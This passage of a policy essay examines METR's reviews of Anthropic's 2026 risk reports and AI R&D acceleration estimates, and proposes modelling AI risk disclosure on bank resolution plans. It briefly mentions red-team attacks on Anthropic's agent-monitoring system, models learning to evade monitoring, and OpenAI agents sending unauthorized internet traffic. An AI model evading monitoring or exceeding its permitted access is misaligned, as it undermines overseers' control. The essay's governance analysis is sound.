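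METR did review the argument, and judged in May 2026 that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research. METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk because of problems with its sample size, framing and questions. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. METR would have missed these problems if it had reviewed only the redactions.

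In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR use their most capable internal models and read the models' raw reasoning for a pilot study of the risks from AI agents working inside the companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to the conclusions. Such a statement is useful even to readers who cannot see the evidence, because it limits how much the missing material could change the result.

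The terms of an external review matter as much as the reviewers' access. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed part of the August 2026 report for METR. Anthropic had the right to redact or veto their review. It did neither, and they did not change any conclusions at its request. But under such terms, the public cannot tell whether a company has vetoed a more critical review unless the evaluator is free to disclose the veto.

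On October 15, 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced a different arrangement, in which a METR team would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic said it wanted to be publicly accountable but could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of the information could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, was commercially sensitive. Evaluators would see this information and publish "evidence and reasoned conclusions" about the risks. In the first large test, three weeks later, METR was able to publish much more of its conclusions than of its evidence.

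### METR's assessment of November 2026

On November 5, 2026, METR published its estimate of how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. This matters for safety because if models help build their successors, dangerous abilities could arrive sooner than a company or its regulators expect.

METR's study of Anthropic ran from August 12 to October 29 and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed Anthropic staff about fifteen times and examined internal data on test scores, training, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. It took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free, mostly to analyze data. Anthropic could decline individual requests, but METR got more access than it expected, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly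 Redacted* (2026). METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They were very uncertain and would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. METR compared how quickly the score rose before and after October 2025:

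speed-up = yearly rise in the score since October 2025 ÷ yearly rise before it

The answer depends heavily on how METR made the comparison:

| Basis | Estimated speed-up |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Analysis including other developers' models | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 |

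The confidence interval covers only uncertainty about each model's score, not the choice of models or assumptions about the tests' difficulty.

A simplified example with invented figures shows why the earlier period matters. If Anthropic's scores rose 10 points a year before October 2025 and 19 points a year afterward, the speed-up is 1.9. But if the tests understated Anthropic's early progress and the true rate was 14 points a year, the speed-up is only about 1.4, even though the recent scores are the same. METR gave this kind of understatement as one explanation for the lower figure it got with other developers' models. The other was that Anthropic may tune its models less closely to the tests.

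The team also estimated that about 80 percent of the acceleration came from AI, and called this a subjective and substantially uncertain judgment. It was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause, but one researcher at Anthropic thought hiring was probably the largest factor. In informal polls, staff said the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR gave these answers little weight. A researcher who can set up an experiment in an afternoon may still have to wait for a long training run, and the experiment may not produce anything useful.

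### What Anthropic redacted and what readers can check

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but METR could say that Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended on what was missing. The assessment therefore opens by stating that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. It also includes a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss. Some redactions were difficult even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

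Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". In a post that Brinsa cites, Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for Anthropic's safety framework, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. McCandlish defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other laboratories go faster.

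This is a plausible safety reason, since a faster race between developers would leave less time to make models safe. But a company that only wanted to protect its lead would say the same thing. The public and commercial interests favor the same redactions here, so outsiders cannot tell from the explanation which one determined how much Anthropic removed. METR recorded the reason without endorsing it, and warned that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

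Readers can still check part of the argument. They can see METR's method and how much the result changes under different assumptions, and they can compare the scores of released and internal models. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at released models could argue that the rate of progress had barely changed, apart from a single jump. That is much harder to argue when the internal models are included.

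But readers cannot repeat the interviews or examine most of the internal training data. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic also redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, which matters for predicting whether the acceleration will continue. The public evidence alone is consistent with anything from a slight speed-up to almost a tripling. Anyone convinced by METR's estimate of about a twofold speed-up is partly trusting evidence that only METR and Anthropic have seen.

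Some facts support that trust. METR took no payment for the work, had publicly criticized Anthropic's February report, and disclosed that not everyone on the team agreed. But METR needs Anthropic's permission to do this work again, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms with the company.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argued in September in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) that it is too early to rely on evaluators to "verify" safety claims, because researchers have no settled methods for measuring the risk that AI escapes human control. Companies do not make standardized claims that an auditor could simply confirm or reject. If only a few evaluators can see the evidence, other researchers cannot challenge their interpretation or develop better methods. The November assessment supports this argument, because METR wrote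 that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Mowshowitz accepted the redactions as necessary to get the assessment at all, but he thought Congress should see the full version and endorsed the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A subpoena would give the government a copy without giving one to competitors, if Congress kept it confidential.

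### The public and private versions of the August report

METR also compared the public version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report with a private one. The public version ran to 186 pages, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2* (2026), and was candid in some ways. In it, Anthropic raised from "very low" to "low" its estimate of the risk that its models would act against their developers' intentions in high-stakes situations, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic also disclosed an internal model, "Model 2", that appeared to be more powerful than its best released model and that it did not plan to release. SB 53 would not have required a transparency report on Model 2.

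The public version was more reassuring than the private one about how much AI was accelerating research. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up but put it at less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa, the central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

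The public statement accurately summarized the central estimate but left out the uncertainty, which Anthropic could have included without revealing anything about how it trains its models. Rules about redaction are of limited use here, because readers can see that a passage is blacked out and ask about it, but they can't tell from a confident sentence that the private version was more doubtful. SB 53's ban on misleading statements would probably not help either, because it exempts statements that a company makes reasonably and in good faith.

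METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion that the models it had on July 15 posed low catastrophic risk. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. Cotra went further after reading the November assessment, writing in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety framework.

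The correction was slow, coming about 16 weeks after the date the report described. Anthropic published the report on August 14, about a month after that date, and METR's review of this section appeared 12 weeks later. If Anthropic's models were improving at twice the old rate, they made as much progress in those 16 weeks as they would have made in about 32 weeks at the earlier rate.

The correction also depended on Anthropic's cooperation. METR could compare the two versions because Anthropic chose to share the private one. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent its public mission, can request an outside review of a risk report, but Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had not requested one by the time this report was published.

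The table shows who can read each document in full and who, if anyone, publishes a judgment on it.

| Document | Author | Reader of the full version | Publisher of any verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework under California or New York law | Developer | Developer; no official has routine access to redacted text | None required |
| System card or transparency report | Developer | Developer, and any evaluators it admits | None required |
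| Summary of risks from internal use | Developer | California's Office of Emergency Services; from 2027, New York's Department of Financial Services | None required |
| Framework and model report under the EU Code | Developer | EU AI Office | None required |
| Anthropic's August 2026 risk report | Anthropic | Anthropic and METR | METR, for two sections |
| November 2026 assessment of AI research at Anthropic | METR | METR and Anthropic | METR, subject to Anthropic's redactions |

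## How far the bank model fits AI safety documents

The law requires banks to give regulators their whole resolution plans, but METR could compare the two versions of Anthropic's August report only because Anthropic agreed. Several authors have proposed supervising AI developers more like banks. None appears to have considered whether AI safety documents should follow the arrangement for resolution plans, with a public section, a confidential section and a published letter from the regulators.

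### Who has borrowed from bank regulation

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023) suggests that regulators could publicly name developers that break the rules. That proposal is narrower than the bank practice, since the agencies publish letters on banks that pass as well as banks that fail.

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) matches six tools from bank regulation with possible equivalents for AI. The equivalent of a resolution plan is a plan for retiring a dangerous model or shutting it down in an emergency. A developer that had to write one would learn in advance which of its systems depended on the model, much as banks learned which subsidiaries shared software. Mehta points out that Anthropic's early safety policy included commitments to pause, which the company replaced in 2026 with safety roadmaps and risk reports.

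Mehta based the AI disclosure proposal on a different banking tool, the international rules on what banks must publish about their capital and risks. The AI version would require developers to publish their computing use, safety test results and number of incidents. Mehta does not mention that resolution plans also have a public section.

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation modeled its August 2026 blueprint, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, on the Federal Reserve's standing supervision of the largest banks. The blueprint would cover developers that have trained a model with at least 10^26 computing operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. These developers would publish safety frameworks and regular risk reports, and file confidential quarterly reports on how much of their AI research they had automated. A government team would examine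 their safety practices.

The blueprint therefore divides information between the public and the government. But the group modeled the quarterly reports on those that listed companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which investors can read. The public would see only summaries of the safety and oversight material, and a yearly report that combined information from all the developers.

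The closest match to the bank arrangement is in *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), a paper about who has the authority to stop an AI project. Under its proposal, developers would record every important decision before acting on it. A supervisor would read the whole record, while the public would read a summary identifying who made the decision and whether anyone had challenged it. Developers could withhold information from the summary only for a stated reason and period.

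Rosenbacke and colleagues drew on bank supervision here, not on resolution plans. In their view, a bank supervisor is effective for three reasons: the bank does not pay it directly, everyone knows the order in which penalties escalate, and it can ultimately order the bank to stop. Anthropic had cited bank supervision as a model for its embedded evaluators, but Rosenbacke and colleagues found that its plan lacked all three features. Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for this kind of decision review.

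Government officials have also looked to the financial sector. Claims Journal (2026) reported that in July 2026 the US administration was considering a new watchdog for AI models. Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, had compared his own proposed watchdog to FINRA, an industry-funded body that regulates brokerage firms under the SEC's authority.

### The case for copying the arrangement

The bank arrangement has three parts that support one another. First, a fixed list of public topics makes it harder for a company to drop a subject once it becomes embarrassing, and lets readers compare companies. Second, the company gives the full version to a body that can judge it. Third, that body publishes its verdict, which gives outsiders some reason to believe or doubt a text they cannot check.

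A simplified example shows what a reviewer's verdict adds. Suppose ten developers each publish a report concluding that their models are acceptably safe, but only six of the conclusions are sound. A reader who picks a report at random has a 60 percent chance of picking a sound one, and the public text may not help them choose. Now suppose a reviewer reads the full versions, passes the six sound reports and fails three of the other four. Six of the seven reports that pass are sound, so a reader who picks from those has about an 86 percent chance of picking a sound one. If the reviewer passes all ten, the chance remains 60 percent.

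In October 2016, Wells Fargo and JPMorgan made almost the same public claim to have fixed their plans, and readers learned that one of the claims was wrong only from the agencies' December announcement. Anthropic's August report raises a similar problem, because the public version left out the company's doubts about how much AI was speeding up its research. A reviewer with both versions and a duty to publish could have disclosed those doubts.

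Existing AI rules supply some parts of the bank model but not all three. California's rules have a fixed list of topics but no reviewer, and the EU's AI Office receives nearly complete documents but does not have to publish a judgment. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for developers to engage at least one qualified independent evaluator, who would publish a review of their risk reports. That would supply a published judgment, but the developer would apparently choose the evaluator.

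### A findings letter that stays private

Americans for Responsible Innovation also published a fictional account of its blueprint in operation, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Frontier Scenario*. It follows an invented company, Unicorn AI, through a disagreement with its examiners:

1. Unicorn files a safety framework. The regulator approves it and posts it in a public catalog.
2. Unicorn gives 45 days' notice that it wants to use a new model internally. A federal team gets 30 days to test a version without the usual safeguards.
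3. The team gets much further than Unicorn's own testers on cyberattack tasks. It concludes that the model has crossed a threshold in the framework, while Unicorn had placed it just below.
4. The chief examiner sends Unicorn a findings letter. Unicorn has seven days to reply with a plan, and it keeps the model out of use in the meantime because its own framework requires that.
5. They settle the matter within a few weeks, and the exchange "never becomes public".

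In this imagined world, anyone could look up Unicorn's threshold, but outsiders would not learn that Unicorn had misjudged its model. The public would be in much the same position as bank investors in 2014, when the letters to individual banks were confidential. Any other developers making the same testing mistake would find out indirectly a few months later, when the regulator raised its minimum standard for cyber testing.

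The scenario's author, Morgan Plummer, writes that no one "ever had to take a developer's word" for what its models could do. This is true of the examiners, but the public would have to trust that the examiners were doing their job, without seeing findings on any particular company to judge them by.

It makes sense to keep such a letter private at first because it describes a model that is unusually good at cyberattacks and does not yet have adequate safeguards, so publication might encourage someone to steal the model. That reason mostly disappears once the safeguards are in place. The regulator could then publish the finding, the repair and the fact that the company had disagreed, while still withholding the test methods. Secrecy does not seem essential to the blueprint, and this part of the scenario could be changed without changing anything else.

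### Who holds the full text

No US agency has the kind of access to an AI developer's risk report that the Federal Reserve and FDIC have to a bank's resolution plan, so METR has come closest to acting as a supervisor.

METR meets the first of Rosenbacke and colleagues' conditions reasonably well. It took no payment for its November assessment of Anthropic, and in August 2026 it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. But it acknowledges that AI companies give it access and free use of their models for its research. It has no series of penalties to threaten and no power to stop anything.

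Anyone who holds the confidential text also has to protect it. Attackers stole one of METR's access keys for public models in 2026 and later probed its publicly accessible systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. A reviewer that held full risk reports from several developers would be a much more attractive target. It would be safer for reviewers to read the most dangerous material on the developer's premises and take no copies. The bank record offers little guidance on this, because a stolen resolution plan would not help anyone build a weapon.

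### Standards and penalties

Congress gave the bank agencies a vague test and strong penalties. California and New York require AI developers to follow the frameworks they write, but do not require those frameworks to be adequate. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes adding a federal minimum standard, with separate examinations of whether a framework meets it and whether the developer follows the framework. Under its proposal, officials could halt a model immediately in an emergency, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government had asked a court to extend it.

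According to the group, the Trump administration was already regularly blocking the release of advanced models in August 2026, "based on unspecified criteria". Before 2016, banks had similarly complained to the GAO that they faced penalties under a test the agencies had not explained. A developer that does not know why officials blocked its model will have trouble fixing it, and the public cannot tell whether officials are treating competitors alike.

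An AI standard could look more exact than "credible", the standard for bank plans. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketches an argument for a model's safety in which the risk is unacceptable if the model has at least a 1 in 10 million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people. But experience could not confirm a figure that low. After n years of operation without such an event, we can be about 95 percent confident that the yearly risk is below roughly 3 ÷ n. Confirming a risk below 1 in 10 million would therefore take about 30 million years of operation, by one system or in total across many independent systems.

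The reviewer would therefore have to judge the developer's reasoning, as the agencies do with a resolution plan, but might have less to check it against. A bank's assets must equal its liabilities plus its capital, so some errors show up as an imbalance. Mehta notes that AI capability has no such accounting identity to audit. Mehta also anticipates the objection that ratios borrowed from banking could look rigorous and give false assurance, and proposes testing them in a pilot first. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that critics have made a similar complaint about safety cases, and that there is little empirical evidence of how well safety cases work.

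Outsiders can already grade AI companies' public safety documents. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Anthropic's safety policy 90 percent for its commitments to share test results and 50 percent for its commitments to have other parties replicate them. The bank agencies have never published scores this specific. But these scores measure what a company has promised, and someone with access to the evidence has to check whether it keeps those promises.

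Penalties help only if regulators are willing to use them. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite Credit Suisse, whose Swiss supervisor had broad powers and had been concerned about the bank for years but never used its strongest measures. The plans may also go unused. In a law review article, Zhang (2026) writes that "nobody seemed to bother" with living wills during the panic of March 2023. One reason is that Silicon Valley Bank's parent did not have to file a section 165(d) plan.

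An AI risk report has an advantage over a bank's resolution plan because it makes claims about models that already exist, so reviewers can test many of those claims without waiting for a disaster. In March 2026, a METR employee finished three weeks of attacks on part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI agents, and METR reported several new vulnerabilities. This resembles the derivatives test that Citigroup failed, since in both cases reviewers asked the company to demonstrate an ability it had described.

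### When reviewers disagree

In 2016 and again in 2024, the public learned that the FDIC and the Federal Reserve disagreed about particular banks' plans. These disagreements were informative because both agencies had read the full plans.

AI developers rarely have two reviewers who see the same evidence. METR disclosed that its team was not unanimous in November, but the team's members all worked for one organization under one agreement with Anthropic. The blueprint would eventually have both the government and an accredited private evaluator examine each kind of risk. A marked difference between their findings would prompt further scrutiny, but the public would benefit only if someone published that difference.

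AI regulators should probably not copy the rule that both agencies must agree before a bank faces penalties. When an AI risk is severe, one reviewer's finding could be enough to justify a temporary halt, with a quick appeal. Publishing both reviewers' opinions would be useful under either rule.

### What publication could harm

Regulators redact bank plans mainly to prevent runs and protect trade secrets. AI developers worry about people who would misuse a model, attackers who would break into the company, and rivals who would copy its methods. These concerns differ in how long the information stays dangerous:

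| Information | Who could exploit it | How long it stays sensitive |
|---|---|---|
| How little cash a bank's parent can hold before filing for bankruptcy | Short-term creditors | Until the figures are out of date |
| The likely buyer of a bank's business | Buyers and competitors | Until the bank sells the business or changes its plan |
| A gap in an AI developer's monitoring | Attackers, or a model that learns how to avoid detection | Until the developer fixes it |
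| A way to get weapons instructions from a model | Malicious users | Possibly for years, if others can apply it to similar models |
| A training method that speeds up AI research | Rival developers | Until they discover it themselves |

Keeping information about JPMorgan's London branch secret probably mattered less once the bank had moved some of the parent's deposits, and many AI redactions could expire in the same way. Rosenbacke and colleagues' rule that redactions should last for a stated period would work well for details of a monitoring gap. It would be reckless to apply it to weapons instructions, which should stay secret for as long as they are useful.

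Publishing an unfavorable verdict is probably less dangerous for an AI developer than for a bank. Depositors who read that their bank cannot fail safely may withdraw their money and cause it to fail. If customers cancel their subscriptions after reading that an AI company's safety report is weak, the company loses revenue, but that does not itself make its models more dangerous. The company might cut its safety budget in response, though, and a detailed account of a model's hacking skills could attract people who want to steal it.

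Mehta also points out that AI has no equivalent of the creditors who constantly reprice a bank's risk. Anthropic now has public shareholders, but they bear only a small part of the damage if a model harms strangers, so its share price is a poor measure of safety. The argument that disclosure influences investors is therefore weaker for AI, but it was not strong for banks either, because the evidence that resolution plans changed investors' behavior was mixed. Publication can still inform lawmakers, customers and other researchers.

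Redactions of information that could help rival AI companies move faster are the hardest case, because they can serve both safety and profit. Banks have less of this problem, since the financial system may become safer if a competitor copies a bank's resolution strategy. For AI, this overlap between safety and profit is a reason to have someone other than the company decide which redactions to allow.

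### How long a review can take

The agencies published their May 2026 letters 325 days after the July 1, 2025, filing deadline, or about 10.7 months.

AI could change a great deal in that time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (METR, 2025) introduced a common measure of such change, a model's "time horizon". A model with a two-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take skilled people two hours, though it may finish them much faster.

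In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimated that the horizon of the best public models was doubling about every 3.6 months. The calculation is:

number of doublings = months elapsed ÷ months per doubling = 10.7 ÷ 3.6 ≈ 3

growth in time horizon = 2^3 = 8

If the best model had a three-hour horizon when its developer filed a report, the best model when the letter arrived would have a horizon of about 24 hours. The same calculation works for other review periods:

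| Period | Length | Doublings | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal testing in the Unicorn scenario | 30 days | 0.3 | 1.2 times |
| Usual deadline for a bank to correct a deficiency | 90 days | 0.8 | 1.8 times |
| Date covered by Anthropic's August report to METR's last review of it | 113 days | 1.0 | 2 times |
| Letters on the banks' July 2025 plans | 325 days | 3.0 | 8 times |
| Time between G-SIB filings | 2 years | 6.7 | About 100 times |

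The figures assume a steady trend. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10 percent under every variation tried, so the bank review spans 2.7 to 3.3 doublings. The horizons themselves were less certain, and one kind of systematic error could shift them by a factor of 2.3. Such an error cancels out in the ratio of two horizons if it affects every model equally. But the doubling time could also be wrong if METR's human testers were stronger on the harder tasks, which the author could not check.

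An eightfold longer time horizon does not make a model eight times as dangerous. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon is measured on self-contained, well-specified tasks that people attempted with little background knowledge. Most real work depends on context. Models are also weaker when success is a matter of judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). This suggests that AI could not yet take over the creative part of a safety review, so reviewers may not speed up as quickly as the models improve.

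The calculation also concerns the best models available. A reviewer's letter that arrives after 11 months could still be correct about the model in the report, but the developer would probably have replaced that model by then. Banks usually change more slowly, though Silicon Valley Bank failed while the FDIC was still reviewing a plan only a few months old.

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that developers publish how long each new system took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. They also want developers to state in advance which checks they must finish before the next important step. They caution that comparing the two times gives only a warning sign, because a long review can still be inadequate. Even people inside a company may need time to understand what they have seen. OpenAI engineers noticed some unauthorized internet traffic from AI agents in May 2026 but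 did not grasp its wider significance until an audit in July.

### Dividing a real risk report

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is a good test of the bank arrangement. It covers the company's models together, including one the company did not plan to release, so it resembles a resolution plan more than a system card does. Carnegie Endowment (2025) similarly argues that AI regulation should address a developer's activities as a whole, including those unrelated to a particular model. The report is also a good test because METR's reviews show some of what the public version left out.

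The table shows one way to divide the report. The reviewers could be two government agencies or, until a law creates those agencies, two evaluators paid from a common fund.

| Subject | Public section | Confidential section | Published letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Every model above a set capability level, including Model 2, and who may use it | Size, design and training methods | Whether the list is complete |
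| Automated research | The central estimate of just under a twofold speed-up, the chance that it exceeds two, and the company's threshold | Internal test scores, computing data and survey responses | The reviewers' own estimate, and whether they think the company has crossed the threshold |
| Misaligned behavior | The rise in estimated risk from "very low" to "low", with the main reasons | Details that would help a model or an attacker avoid monitoring | What the reviewers tested, and how serious the failures were |
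| Earlier criticism | Each previous finding and what the company did about it | Technical details of repairs | Which findings remain open |
| Redactions | The place, reason and expiry date of each one | The full text | Whether the missing text changes any conclusion |

The reviewers could write the following about automated research without helping a rival train a model: the company's central estimate is reasonable, a higher figure is more likely than the public summary suggests, and one reviewer believes the company has crossed its threshold.

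The bank record informs several of these choices:

- **A complete list of models.** Eight of the eleven banks that filed in 2012 left at least one large subsidiary off their public lists. A capability level would leave AI developers less room for interpretation than the word "material" left the banks.
- **Weaknesses in the public section.** The eleven public topics never required a bank to disclose its weaknesses. Banks described them more openly in 2016, after the agencies had published the letters.
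- **A separate grade from each reviewer.** In 2024 the single label "shortcoming" covered both Citigroup's plan, which the FDIC had rejected, and three plans that neither agency had rejected.
- **A list of what remains open.** The agencies' May 2026 announcement did not mention Citigroup's unresolved data problem, so a reader had to look elsewhere for it.
- **Tests with changed conditions.** Citigroup's written account of its derivatives capabilities was reassuring until the agencies gave the bank a new scenario.

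The bank schedule is less useful for AI. Two years between reports would be far too long, and a fixed date could miss a sudden advance. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues has a better trigger. A developer allows for a certain amount of improvement in a model and must prepare a new safety case once the model exceeds it. In their example, one limit is passed when additional training uses more than 10 percent of the computing power of the original training run. The reviewers could publish a short letter with only the main conclusions within 30 days of each report and a fuller one within 90 days, though 90 days is still long enough for most of a doubling.

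The letter should also disclose how much checking the reviewers did. Mehta suggests adding up the hours that experts spend trying to make a model fail, weighted by their independence and access:

weighted hours = sum of (hours × independence × access)

Mehta's illustration gives full access to a model's internals a weight of 1 and ordinary public access a weight of 0.2. An outside team with an independence score of 1 that spends 500 hours using only the public version gets 100 weighted hours. But METR's November assessment would score zero for Anthropic's unreleased models, even though it took roughly 1,100 hours of staff time, because METR did not try those models itself. The reviewers would need to describe their work alongside any such number.

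The developer should be able to request redactions to the reviewers' letter but not block its publication. When the bank agencies publish a letter, they decide what to black out, and JPMorgan could not stop them from releasing the finding that its plan was not credible. Until a law gives AI reviewers the same authority, a contract could give them part of it by letting them disclose every redaction they disagreed with and any attempt to block publication. But the developer could still refuse to sign another contract, whereas a bank cannot opt out of its regulators' review.
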